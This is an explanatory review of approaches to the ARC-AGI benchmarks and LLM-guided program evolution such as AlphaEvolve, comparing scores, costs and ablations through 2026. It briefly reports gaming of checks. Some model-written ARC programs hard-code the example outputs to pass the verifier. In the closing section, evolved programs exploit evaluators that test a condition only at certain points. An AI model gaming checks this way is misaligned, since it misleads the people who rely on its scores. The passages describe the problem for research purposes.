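Explicit structure can also supply training data. Nguyen and Trinh wrote a small language of grid operations, generated 12,000 rules in it, and made 95,993 puzzles from them. They used an ordinary program to confirm that each rule behaved differently from the others on a set of test grids, that each puzzle's examples ruled out the most similar rules, and that simple shortcuts such as cropping the input could not solve the puzzle.

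The NVARC model scored 28.96% on average before any further training. Training it on 1,920 real ARC puzzles raised the average to 31.72% over 22 runs. A model trained on the same real puzzles and all the synthetic puzzles scored 28.61% in its single run. None of the six models trained partly on synthetic puzzles and run alone scored above 29.31%.

Their suggested explanation is that the synthetic puzzles don't look enough like real ones:

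| | Synthetic puzzles | Public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Output has the same shape as the input | 10.2% | 69.8% |
| Output is larger than the input | 0% | 3.4% |
| Typical (median) input size | 750 cells | 361 cells |
| Puzzles whose inputs share a most frequent colour | 0% | 46.7% |

The rules are also narrower. Most select something in the grid, transform it and draw the result, always in a fixed order. In real ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, a rule may apply only when some cue is present, or the puzzle may define a new kind of symbol. Nguyen and Trinh did not test which of these differences matters.

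One of their side experiments makes it unlikely that the network simply failed to learn. After two days of training on 36,000 puzzles from another generator, its accuracy on new puzzles of the same kind rose from 5.8% to 61.7%. On real puzzles, it went from 9 correct grids out of 47 to 8. The network had learned what the generator's language could express, but this did not help it solve real puzzles. Synthetic data can still be useful, since about 90% of the puzzles that NVARC's makers had used to train the network were synthetic. But a language model wrote those puzzles, and it may have produced a wider range of rules than a fixed grammar can.

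### The 2026 winners

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%. Tufa Labs came second, and four teams passed 85%. The best score a year earlier was 24.03% under the same limit of twelve hours on four L4 GPUs, so faster hardware cannot explain the increase.

It is unclear how the winning system works. Faisal credits "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation" for the year's progress but does not describe any of the ARC-AGI-2 entries, and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports the score but not the method. The winner might search over programs, have a model write them, or output grids directly as NVARC does. Until someone describes the published code, this result is not evidence for or against end-to-end models.

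The smaller systems of 2026 don't settle which approach works better. A network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. *ARCANA* (2026) describes a program-writing system with 48 million parameters that scored 32.5% under contest limits. Removing test-time training lowered that system's score by 7.5 points, so part of its performance comes from the method that won in 2024 and 2025. The paper's comparison with other systems is less reliable, because it describes NVARC as built on a different network from the one that Nguyen and Trinh reran.

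ARC-AGI-3, the version with interactive games, had its own Kaggle contest, which Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. Earlier in the year, ARC Prize had described a prize-winning entry by the same team, called The Duck, in which an open model with 27 billion parameters writes and runs Python code as it plays. The other two winners at that stage had their models pick each move directly. Tufa Labs kept the surrounding software simple and found that hand-made tools hurt performance. The team attributed its gains to better base models and to the model's ability to look at the game as an image. If the final entry kept this design, it resembles the simple Lean agents such as h1, which also let the model run code and choose its own strategy.

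## Experiments that add program writing to frontier models on ARC

The Kaggle contests ruled out commercial models, but developers working outside them could use the strongest models in program-writing loops and spend hundreds of dollars on a single puzzle. Their experiments show how much program writing adds to a strong model and how long the advantage lasts as newer models appear.

### How a refinement loop works

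ARC Prize calls this method a refinement loop, because it repeatedly turns one program into a better one with the help of feedback. Here is a tiny puzzle with two examples:

```
example 1          example 2
1 0      0 1       1 2      2 1
0 0  →   0 0       0 0  →   0 0
```

1. The model reads the examples and writes a program. Suppose it guesses that the rule is a quarter turn clockwise.
2. The harness runs the program on both examples. The first comes out right, but the second has two wrong cells out of four.
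3. The harness sends the wrong grid back to the model together with the expected one. The model writes a new program, which mirrors the grid from left to right.
4. If no program fits yet, the harness ranks the candidates by how much they got right, and the model revises the best ones.
5. When a program reproduces every example, the harness runs it on the test grid.

The examples serve as the verifier, but a program can pass all of them without containing a rule. Trelis found that roughly 5% to 20% of the programs its models wrote had output grids typed directly into the code. Such programs are readable, but they usually fail on the test grid.

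### From GPT-4o to Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-1

In mid-2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle and repair some of the failures. According to Trelis, this solved about 50% of ARC-AGI-1. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), said GPT-4o alone scored 5%. The two scores may come from different sets of puzzles, but that could hardly explain a tenfold gap. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) puts the cost of Greenblatt's method at around $400 per puzzle.

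The lead lasted about six months, until OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024 within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit for the whole test. With 172 times as much compute, it scored 87.5%. The model had trained on ARC's public training puzzles.

Later program writers became much cheaper:

| System | Base model | Form of the candidates | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2024 | GPT-4o | Python | About 50% | About $400 |
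| Berman, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Python | 53.6% | $29 |
| SOAR, 2025 | Open models, fine-tuned | Python | 52% | – |
| Berman, 2025 | Grok 4 | English | 79.6% | $8.42 |
| Pang, 2025 | Grok 4 | Python | 77.1% | $2.56 |
| Moghe and Chin, 2026 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Python | 67.25% | $0.62 |

These systems did not all attempt the same set of puzzles, so small differences in score mean little.

Jeremy Berman's score rose 26 points after the switch from Python to English, but Berman also replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the much stronger Grok 4. Pang's system is a better comparison because it used Grok 4 to write Python. It scored 2.5 points less than Berman's for less than a third of the cost. On the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, both scored just under 30%. With Grok 4, then, requiring executable programs barely lowered the score and may have saved money.

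Some of the saving probably came from Pang's growing library of useful pieces of program, which the model can reuse on later puzzles. For example, if one puzzle needed a function that finds the largest shape, the model can call that function in the next puzzle instead of writing it again.

Another drawback of English instructions is that a neural network has to carry them out, while a Python program runs the same way however weak the model that wrote it. Trelis tried Berman's method with a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, and it worked on easy ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but not on ARC-AGI-2.

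Some rules are awkward to write as code. Lewis Hemens, who worked on the Trelis project, wrote a program by hand for one ARC-AGI-2 puzzle and found this much harder than solving the puzzle by clicking on cells. Irregular shapes are easier to describe in words than cell by cell. But if this difficulty seriously limited Grok 4, Berman's English version should have beaten Pang's Python version by more than it did.

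### Why SOAR did not carry over to ARC-AGI-2

SOAR trains its models on their own attempts, including wrong programs. If a puzzle calls for a rotation and the model writes a program that mirrors the grid, the program is a correct answer to a different puzzle. SOAR therefore replaces the expected outputs with the program's outputs and trains on the result.

Trelis could not collect enough good programs for ARC-AGI-2. After heavy sampling from strong models such as GPT-5, the team had fully correct programs for only 8 of the 120 public evaluation puzzles. It also found no clear sign that training on relabelled wrong programs helped.

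Networks that output grids directly can start test-time training as soon as they receive a puzzle, because they train on its example grids. Program-writing systems first have to find programs worth training on. This helps explain why grid-writing networks such as NVARC did so much better than program-writing systems on the contest machine in 2025.

### Revising a program or writing a new one

Revising programs in a refinement loop takes computing power that could be used to write new ones. Trelis compared each round of revision with writing the same number of new programs, and revision never did better on ARC-AGI-2.

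Trelis explains the result by noting that scores rise roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples. If every doubling adds three points, for example, going from 32 programs to 64 takes 32 more programs, while going from 1,024 to 2,048 takes 1,024 more for the same gain. Revision becomes worthwhile only when new samples are that inefficient, which Trelis expects to happen after hundreds or thousands of samples per puzzle. The contest machine could not generate that many.

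Trelis worked mainly with small models, and Julien Pourcel, one of SOAR's developers, told the team that revision had needed models of more than 14 billion parameters even on ARC-AGI-1. But Moghe and Chin got a similar result with the much larger DeepSeek V3.2 on the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. In their pipeline, five copies of the model describe the pattern in words, and another copy uses the descriptions to write a program. The score fell by only 0.75 points when they stopped sending failed examples back to the model, compared with 5.75 points when they removed a scratchpad the model used for reasoning between steps.

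Letting the model request new descriptions of the pattern when its program kept failing helped more. This second version raised the score from 57.5% to 67.25%, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 6.5 to 13.25 points. The model requested new descriptions on about three quarters of the puzzles that only the second version solved. A model that has misunderstood a puzzle can spend many rounds repairing code for the wrong rule, so a new description is more useful than another correction.

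Moghe and Chin also report that the same model scored 15.5% when it answered in one try and 30% when prompted to reason in steps. The system's 52-point gain over the one-try score reflects much more computing as well as the programs. A newer model working alone, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, has since outscored the full system, with 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in October 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

### Poetiq and the models that overtook it

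Poetiq's harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% in late 2025, at about 38 times the cost per puzzle. The harness has the model write code for each puzzle, runs the code and fixes the errors. The Decoder reports that it then combines several independent runs and determines when to stop.

Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of the model that reasons for longer, is a fairer comparison for the harness because its cost per puzzle is also high. On one puzzle that both versions solved, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Deep Think used 138,000. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* gives Deep Think's score as 45%, at $77.16 per puzzle, compared with $30.57 for Poetiq. The harness therefore solved about 11 more of the 120 puzzles at 40% of the cost. This is better evidence for program writing than the rise from 31% to 54%, because the system that wrote programs spent less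 per puzzle.

The same article says Poetiq makes fewer than two requests per puzzle on average. That is hard to reconcile with a 38-fold increase in cost, unless each request covers many model calls or the average comes from a cheaper configuration.

By autumn 2026, bare models had left this result far behind:

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
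| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% |
| October 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |

Even Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, now beats the 2025 harness. Some of the rise in scores may come from familiarity with the format, since ARC Prize believes developers have trained their models, deliberately or not, on a lot of ARC-like data. No harness could add more than 4.2 points to GPT-6.2 Astra's score, so ARC-AGI-2 can no longer show whether writing programs helps the best models.

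### Schema and the hidden rules of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 gives explicit structure more opportunity to help, because a player has to discover how each game works. The model receives a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and a list of legal actions, but no rules or stated goal. Scoring compares the number of actions taken on each completed level with a baseline from first-time human players. A system gets 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than that baseline.

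Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe Schema, a harness in which a model first decides which patches of colour are objects and which of their properties matter. The model then writes a program that predicts how each action changes the objects, and tests the program against the moves it has already made.

Suppose pressing "up" has always moved a blue square by one cell. The program predicts the same for the next press, but the square stops at a grey line. The model now has evidence for a new rule, that grey cells block movement. Once the program fits the moves recorded so far, the model can use it to test long plans without using actions in the real game. If the game then departs from the plan, the model revises the program and the plan.

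Schema scored 98.98% on the 25 public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol alone scored 13.33% on the same games. That is a fairer baseline than its 7.78% on hidden games, which was the best score ARC Prize had verified for a bare model at the time.

The Schema scores also benefit from selective reruns. If the first run on a game scored below 80, the team reran the game with a stronger model or setting and kept the higher score. This rule would raise the average even with the same model both times. For example, a system that is equally likely to score 60 or 90 on a game averages 75, but it would average 82.5 if it replayed once after each 60 and kept the higher score. This effect is far too small to explain a rise from 13% to 95%, but it makes Schema's exact scores unsuitable for close comparisons.

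### What the official harness threw away

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offers a different explanation for the low bare scores. The official harness kept the model's past moves and short notes but discarded its private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

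OpenAI made two changes. It kept the reasoning, and it replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a history that has grown too long. A summary can be short; in one configuration that *When the harness decides success* (2026) tested on Gemini 3.8 Flash, the longest of 132 had 3,073 tokens.

With both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as many output tokens. It had no tools and wrote no program to represent the game. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

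OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that the test understated its model's ability. But The Decoder reports that Chollet accepted the argument because the settings are open to all customers and nobody had designed them for ARC. The Decoder also says that Sol's 38.3% beats Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two scores may not be comparable. Sol's comes from the public games, while Opus 5's appears to come from the harder hidden ones, where Sol had scored 7.8%.

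### What a written model of the game adds

Several teams have run GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 25 public games, so comparing their results can show where the large gains come from. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) provides the most useful results because it compares agents that have the same tools and differ mainly in what they must write down.

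| Setup for GPT-5.6 Sol | Must it write the game as a program? | Score on public games |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness | No | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept, with compaction | No | 38.3% |
| Coding agent with text notes | No | 95.97% |
| Schema, with reruns | Yes | 95.35% |
| Coding agent with a tested program | Yes | 98.77% |

By far the largest gain, from 38.3% to 95.97%, comes when the model becomes a coding agent with files, a command line and Python. The agent had to keep a written description of the game in ordinary language, but it did not have to build a simulator. This suggests that Schema's central requirement, a program that represents the whole game, accounts for little of the difference between Schema and the bare model. The result does not show that code is unnecessary, because the agent could still write short scripts at any time.

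Rodionov's main study used two older models and four versions of the agent. The first kept text notes, the second also had to maintain a program that simulates the game, the third received regular prompts to simplify that program, and the fourth also had to check it. The checker replays every recorded move through the program and compares the predicted picture with the real one, cell by cell.

| Model and reasoning effort | Text notes | Program | Simplified program | Simplified and checked program | Tokens, checked program ÷ text notes |
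|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3% | – | – | 99.0% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0% | – | – | 98.8% | 3.4 |

The token ratios weight each kind of token by its price. The two GPT-5.6 rows come from a later version of the harness, so they are comparable with each other but not strictly with the rows above.

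GPT-5.5 performed worse when it had to write a program that was not checked, probably because work on the simulator took effort away from the game. Agents with checked programs performed best in all six settings, but they also received templates and other supporting software, so the checking alone may not explain the result.

Upgrading the model was better value than improving the harness. GPT-5.5 with text notes at high effort scored five points higher than GPT-5.4 with a checked program at extra-high effort. At list prices, the GPT-5.5 run would have cost nearly 40% less in tokens, even though GPT-5.5 costs twice as much per token.

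Each agent played each game only once, so one bad run could change their ranking. With GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, the checked-program agent scored 4.76% on the game r11l, while the text-notes agent scored 90.56%. In other settings, the checked-program agent had scored up to 100% on that game. This one failure lowered its average by 3.4 points, more than its 2.3-point lead over the text-notes agent.

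These results are fairly encouraging for anyone who wants to inspect how an agent understands its surroundings. Adding a program that people can read and run against the record of past moves did not lower the score. However, it used about three times as many tokens with the newer models, and a program that matches past moves may still be wrong about situations the agent has not met.

A searchable memory may provide most of the benefit of writing a game's rules as a program, at a lower token cost. The harness in *PRO-LONG* (2026) gives a basic coding agent a log of the game that it can search with code, and doesn't require it to write the rules as a program. The paper rescored earlier systems, including Schema, with a limit of 500 actions. PRO-LONG came within two to four points of the strongest earlier harness, and its token cost was 4.2 to 5.8 times lower. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox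 and coauthors won first place in ARC Prize's 2026 paper contest with the same idea, a complete history that the model searches with code.

### GPT-6 Astra in two setups

All these harness scores come from public games, which newer models may have been trained on. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results on hidden games in two setups. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compacts long histories.

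| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. The adapter added 35.9 points at maximum effort and 45.1 at high effort. It also cut the cost by a third to more than half, because the model used fewer calls and tokens when it did not have to work out the game again. Poetiq's gain on ARC-AGI-2 had cost 38 times as much.

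So a model can master these games without a harness that makes it write a program. But ARC Prize also found that Astra described the games as logical rules and invented its own compact notation for tracking them and planning moves. The model thus produced something like Schema's program without being told to, except that no computer executed it. Schema's program is easier to inspect because anyone can test it, whereas ARC Prize describes the reasoning stored in the adapter as "opaque".

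ARC Prize now reports both setups. The standard one compares models under identical conditions, and the adapter is closer to how customers use the models.

### Three scores for Claude Fable 5.2

The two setups have led to conflicting figures, most visibly for Claude Fable 5.2, which is reported to score 97.72%, 81.2% and 79% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Results* gives the 97.72% figure, but it lists one score per model without naming the setup. Its scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match those Faisal gives for the adapter, so the 97.72% almost certainly comes from the adapter too.

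| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

The other two figures are both for the standard harness. Mowshowitz gave 79% in November, while Faisal's 81.2% comes from a report on the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. A different effort level or a repeated run could explain the gap. The later figure is probably better, but the choice makes little difference. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 9 to 11 points when both lose their reasoning after each move, and trails it by about two when both keep it.

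## Program evolution guided by an automatic score

Program evolution uses an automatic score to guide a language model through thousands of attempts at writing better code. In an ARC puzzle, a search can stop when it finds the one right answer, but many problems in engineering and mathematics have no known best answer. A computer can still compare two attempts at them. For example, if the task is to fit 26 circles into a unit square and maximize the sum of their radii, a short program can check that no circles overlap and add up the radii.

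### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that pairs a language model with an automatic evaluator. It evolved one Python function of 10 to 20 lines and drew millions of samples from small models. FunSearch is best known for its new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to find large sets of points with no three in a line.

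Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve*, it edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples, which come from two Gemini models, one fast and one more capable. The user supplies a description of the problem, an evaluator and a seed program that works, however badly, according to Google Cloud. The system then runs this loop:

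```
store = [seed program and its score]
until the budget runs out:
    parent, others = choose(store)    # high scores, but varied
    edit  = model(task, parent, others, scores)
    child = apply(edit, parent)
    score = evaluate(child)           # runs the code
    add child and score to store
return the best program in store
```

The evaluator can give each new program an easy test first and reserve the expensive tests for those that pass.

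For most mathematical problems, the evolved program is a search procedure rather than the answer itself. It gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best mathematical object found so far, and its score is that of the best object it finds. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, point out that one slow call to a language model can then start millions of trials that each take little compute. They also say that the evolved search programs are hard to interpret, although people can still study the final object.

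### Multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of numbers, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. For two 2×2 matrices, the schoolbook method uses eight multiplications and Strassen's uses seven. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 matrix whose entries are 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

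The saving grows with the size of the matrix. To multiply two n×n matrices, cut each into a 4×4 array of blocks and multiply the blocks in the same way, until only single numbers remain. The number of multiplications is then 48^k for n = 4^k, or n^(log₄ 48), and

- log₄ 49 = 2.807
- log₄ 48 = 2.792

For n = 1,024, that means about 255 million multiplications instead of 282 million, a saving of 10%.

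However, 48 was not a new number. MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* points out that a trick published by Winograd in 1968 also gives 48:

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂.

Each of the 16 entries of the product needs two multiplications of the first kind, which makes 32. Each correction term depends on only one of the two matrices, so a program can compute these terms once and reuse them. This takes 8 multiplications per matrix, for a total of 48. In 1970 Waksman reduced the total to 46. But the trick works only if a₂b₂ = b₂a₂, which is true of numbers but generally false of matrices, so it fails when the entries are blocks. AlphaEvolve's method doesn't require this, so it works recursively. An earlier DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, had found a recursive method with 47 multiplications, but only for arithmetic modulo 2.

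*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) removed the need for complex numbers a month after AlphaEvolve's announcement. The practical value of AlphaEvolve's method is doubtful because it uses 1,264 additions before any optimisation, compared with 318 for Strassen's, according to MaplePrimes.

The language model improved a standard numerical optimiser that searches for multiplication methods, and the optimiser then found the 48 products. In the example Novikov and colleagues give, 15 rounds of edits added random noise, a penalty for coefficients that are not multiples of one half, and several other techniques. The evaluator ran each version from many random starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications it reached. The same approach improved the record for 14 matrix sizes.

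### Savings inside Google

Google's data centres assign each incoming job to a machine with room for it. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, those processors are wasted. AlphaEvolve found a rule that ranks the available machines by

−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

where c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take and m is the share of its free memory. A job that takes 20% of each scores −2.4, while one that takes 20% of the processors and 80% of the memory scores −5.25. The rule therefore prefers machines on which the job uses up both resources evenly. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average.

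Google also considered a neural network trained by reinforcement learning for this job, but chose the formula because it performed better and was easier to understand, debug and deploy.

Another evolved rule made an important step in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve did this kind of tuning in days, when it had taken engineers months. It also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, but the ordinary design software found the same saving later in the process. According to daily.dev, by May 2026 AlphaEvolve had also cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes, and outside companies could buy access to AlphaEvolve.

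All these figures come from Google, and they compare evolved code with the code it replaced. They show that the method is useful, but not that evolution was necessary to get the improvements.

### Matched, improved and missed in mathematics

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them, improved on it in about 20%, and fell short on about 5%. Many of the matched results are probably already optimal. Some of the improvements are tiny. One bound went from 0.380926 to 0.380924, and the lower bound on the number of spheres that can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions rose from 592 to 593. Davis, who reviewed both AlphaEvolve and FunSearch, counts 13 mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve succeeded, compared with four for FunSearch.

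Georgiev and colleagues, including Terence Tao, extended the list to 67 problems and reported the failures too. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short in others, though their summary gives no percentages. They think it is good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had taken the time to try, but probably the wrong tool for problems that need a new insight.

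Some of the results were later proved formally. For one problem about finite sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a general construction in three dimensions, Gemini Deep Think proved a formula for its size, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

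Expert advice made a large difference. On a related problem in the plane, AlphaEvolve at first found only sets that were clearly larger than the best known. The researchers then told it what size was possible, without saying how to reach it, and it eventually found several constructions of that size. Setting up a problem usually took the researchers no more than a few hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes other experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

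### Does the evolution matter?

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed on two tasks, matrix multiplication and the sphere problem. Results got worse when they took the background information out of the prompt, and when they turned off evolution by giving the model the same seed program every time instead of its own earlier successes. On the matrix task, using only a small model also hurt. The ablation shows that building on earlier programs helps, but it gives little evidence about whether the elaborate rules for choosing among those programs are worthwhile, because the version without evolution could not use any of them.

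Gideoni, Risi and Gal tested that question directly in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026). AlphaEvolve is not open to outside researchers, so they used ShinkaEvolve, an open system of the same type, and compared it with two simple methods. Random sampling has the model generate many separate programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, gives the model a random selection of those that ran without errors, and has it generate another batch. Neither method uses scores to choose which programs to build on. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used models from the Gemini 2.5 family.

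| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
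| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | Lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Spheres touching in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and random sampling did so on four. The simple methods finished in one to three hours, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten. With 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems.

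ShinkaEvolve had only one run per mathematical problem, so these results don't show that the simple methods are better, but they make it unlikely that the evolutionary components bring a large benefit at this budget. The main evidence against this conclusion is the sphere problem, where AlphaEvolve's 593 is far ahead of every other result. However, ShinkaEvolve, which is also evolutionary, did worst on that problem, so AlphaEvolve's lead probably comes from its extra expert knowledge and its budget, which is unknown but probably much larger.

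Comparisons between evolutionary systems are no clearer. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open system outperformed OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with equal budgets. If two systems were equally good and never tied, each would have about a one-in-four chance of winning at least six of nine problems.

Reformulating the uncertainty inequality problem improved the result more than changing the search method did. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods had all improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly 20 times as large. People wrote the new formulation, as they write the evaluator in all these systems.

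When two systems use different prompts, the better result may also come from hints in the prompt rather than from a better algorithm. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in three out of three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert advice on packing circles, but in one out of three with a plain prompt.

### What changes during a run

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues recorded 121 runs of 100 rounds each from four open systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026). The most common edits adjusted numerical settings. Edits that restructured the algorithm or brought in an outside software library were rarer but more likely to raise the score.

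The researchers then took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and let a standard optimiser adjust the numbers in each, using 24 trials. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run. In one case, the full run had reached a score of 0.521 and the tuned program reached 0.886. Much of the late progress in such runs therefore seems to come from tuning, which a conventional optimiser can do with far fewer calls to a language model.

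In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier. When Pelleriti and colleagues gave a model the same prompt that had led to a breakthrough, it wrote a different program, which typically reached 76% of the original score.

These experiments suggest that most of the gain comes from a capable model, a good formulation of the problem and an evaluator that rejects bad attempts. Building on earlier programs helps on some tasks, but matched tests have not shown a clear benefit from the rules for choosing which ones to build on.

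### General agents in 2026

Some developers have removed the evolutionary controller. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes two such systems: ReASearch, in which a single agent decides what to evaluate, and SimpleEvol, which runs an agent in a loop with very little guidance. The paper's own system keeps a population of programs but lets its agents run experiments between official evaluations.

Simple agents did well in Brilliantov and colleagues' machine-learning competitions and on the Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus solved, which is consistent with the sampling results.

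General-purpose systems have also produced the sort of result that AlphaEvolve was designed to find. The Erdős unit-distance conjecture proposes a limit on how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI disproved it in 2026 with a new arrangement of points and a proof that the arrangement exceeds the limit for infinitely many n.

Later that year OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The exponent from AlphaEvolve's method is 2.792, and the record in 2024 was already 2.371. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, give a simpler version of the proof, with a Lean formalisation. It looks at the multiplication of two polynomials with a coefficients each, which in the long run costs 2a − 1 multiplications. If ω is the exponent, a measure of how much matrix multiplication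 this operation contains leads to

a^(4/3) ≤ (2a − 1)^(3/ω).

For very large a, this can hold only if 4/3 ≤ 3/ω, and so ω ≤ 9/4.

A search over methods for multiplying 4×4 matrices could hardly have reached such a low exponent, because a single method would need 22 or fewer multiplications. But the proof doesn't replace AlphaEvolve's result. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* still gives 48 as the best known number of multiplications for complex or rational matrices and lists 47 as unsolved.

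### When the score is wrong

Program evolution needs a score that is easy enough to compute thousands of times and reliable enough that a higher score means a better solution. It also helps if the score rises gradually as solutions improve. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch each other, Georgiev and colleagues scored the distances between cylinders, which gives near misses some credit, and got better results than they would have expected from counting the pairs that touch. The main limitation on what the method can do is that it mostly can't handle tasks that need laboratory work or human judgement at every step.

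A flawed score can be worse than none, because the search will favour programs that exploit the flaw. Georgiev and colleagues saw programs exploit evaluators that checked a condition only at certain points. Suppose a function must never be negative, but the evaluator tests it only at whole numbers. The function x² − x passes every test because it is 0 at 0 and 1 and positive at every other whole number, but at x = ½ it is −¼. If lower functions earn higher scores, the search will favour functions like this over ones that are never negative.

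Exact checks prevent some of these errors. For the 47-multiplication problem, Epoch AI accepts only whole numbers and exact fractions, so a method that is only approximately correct will fail.

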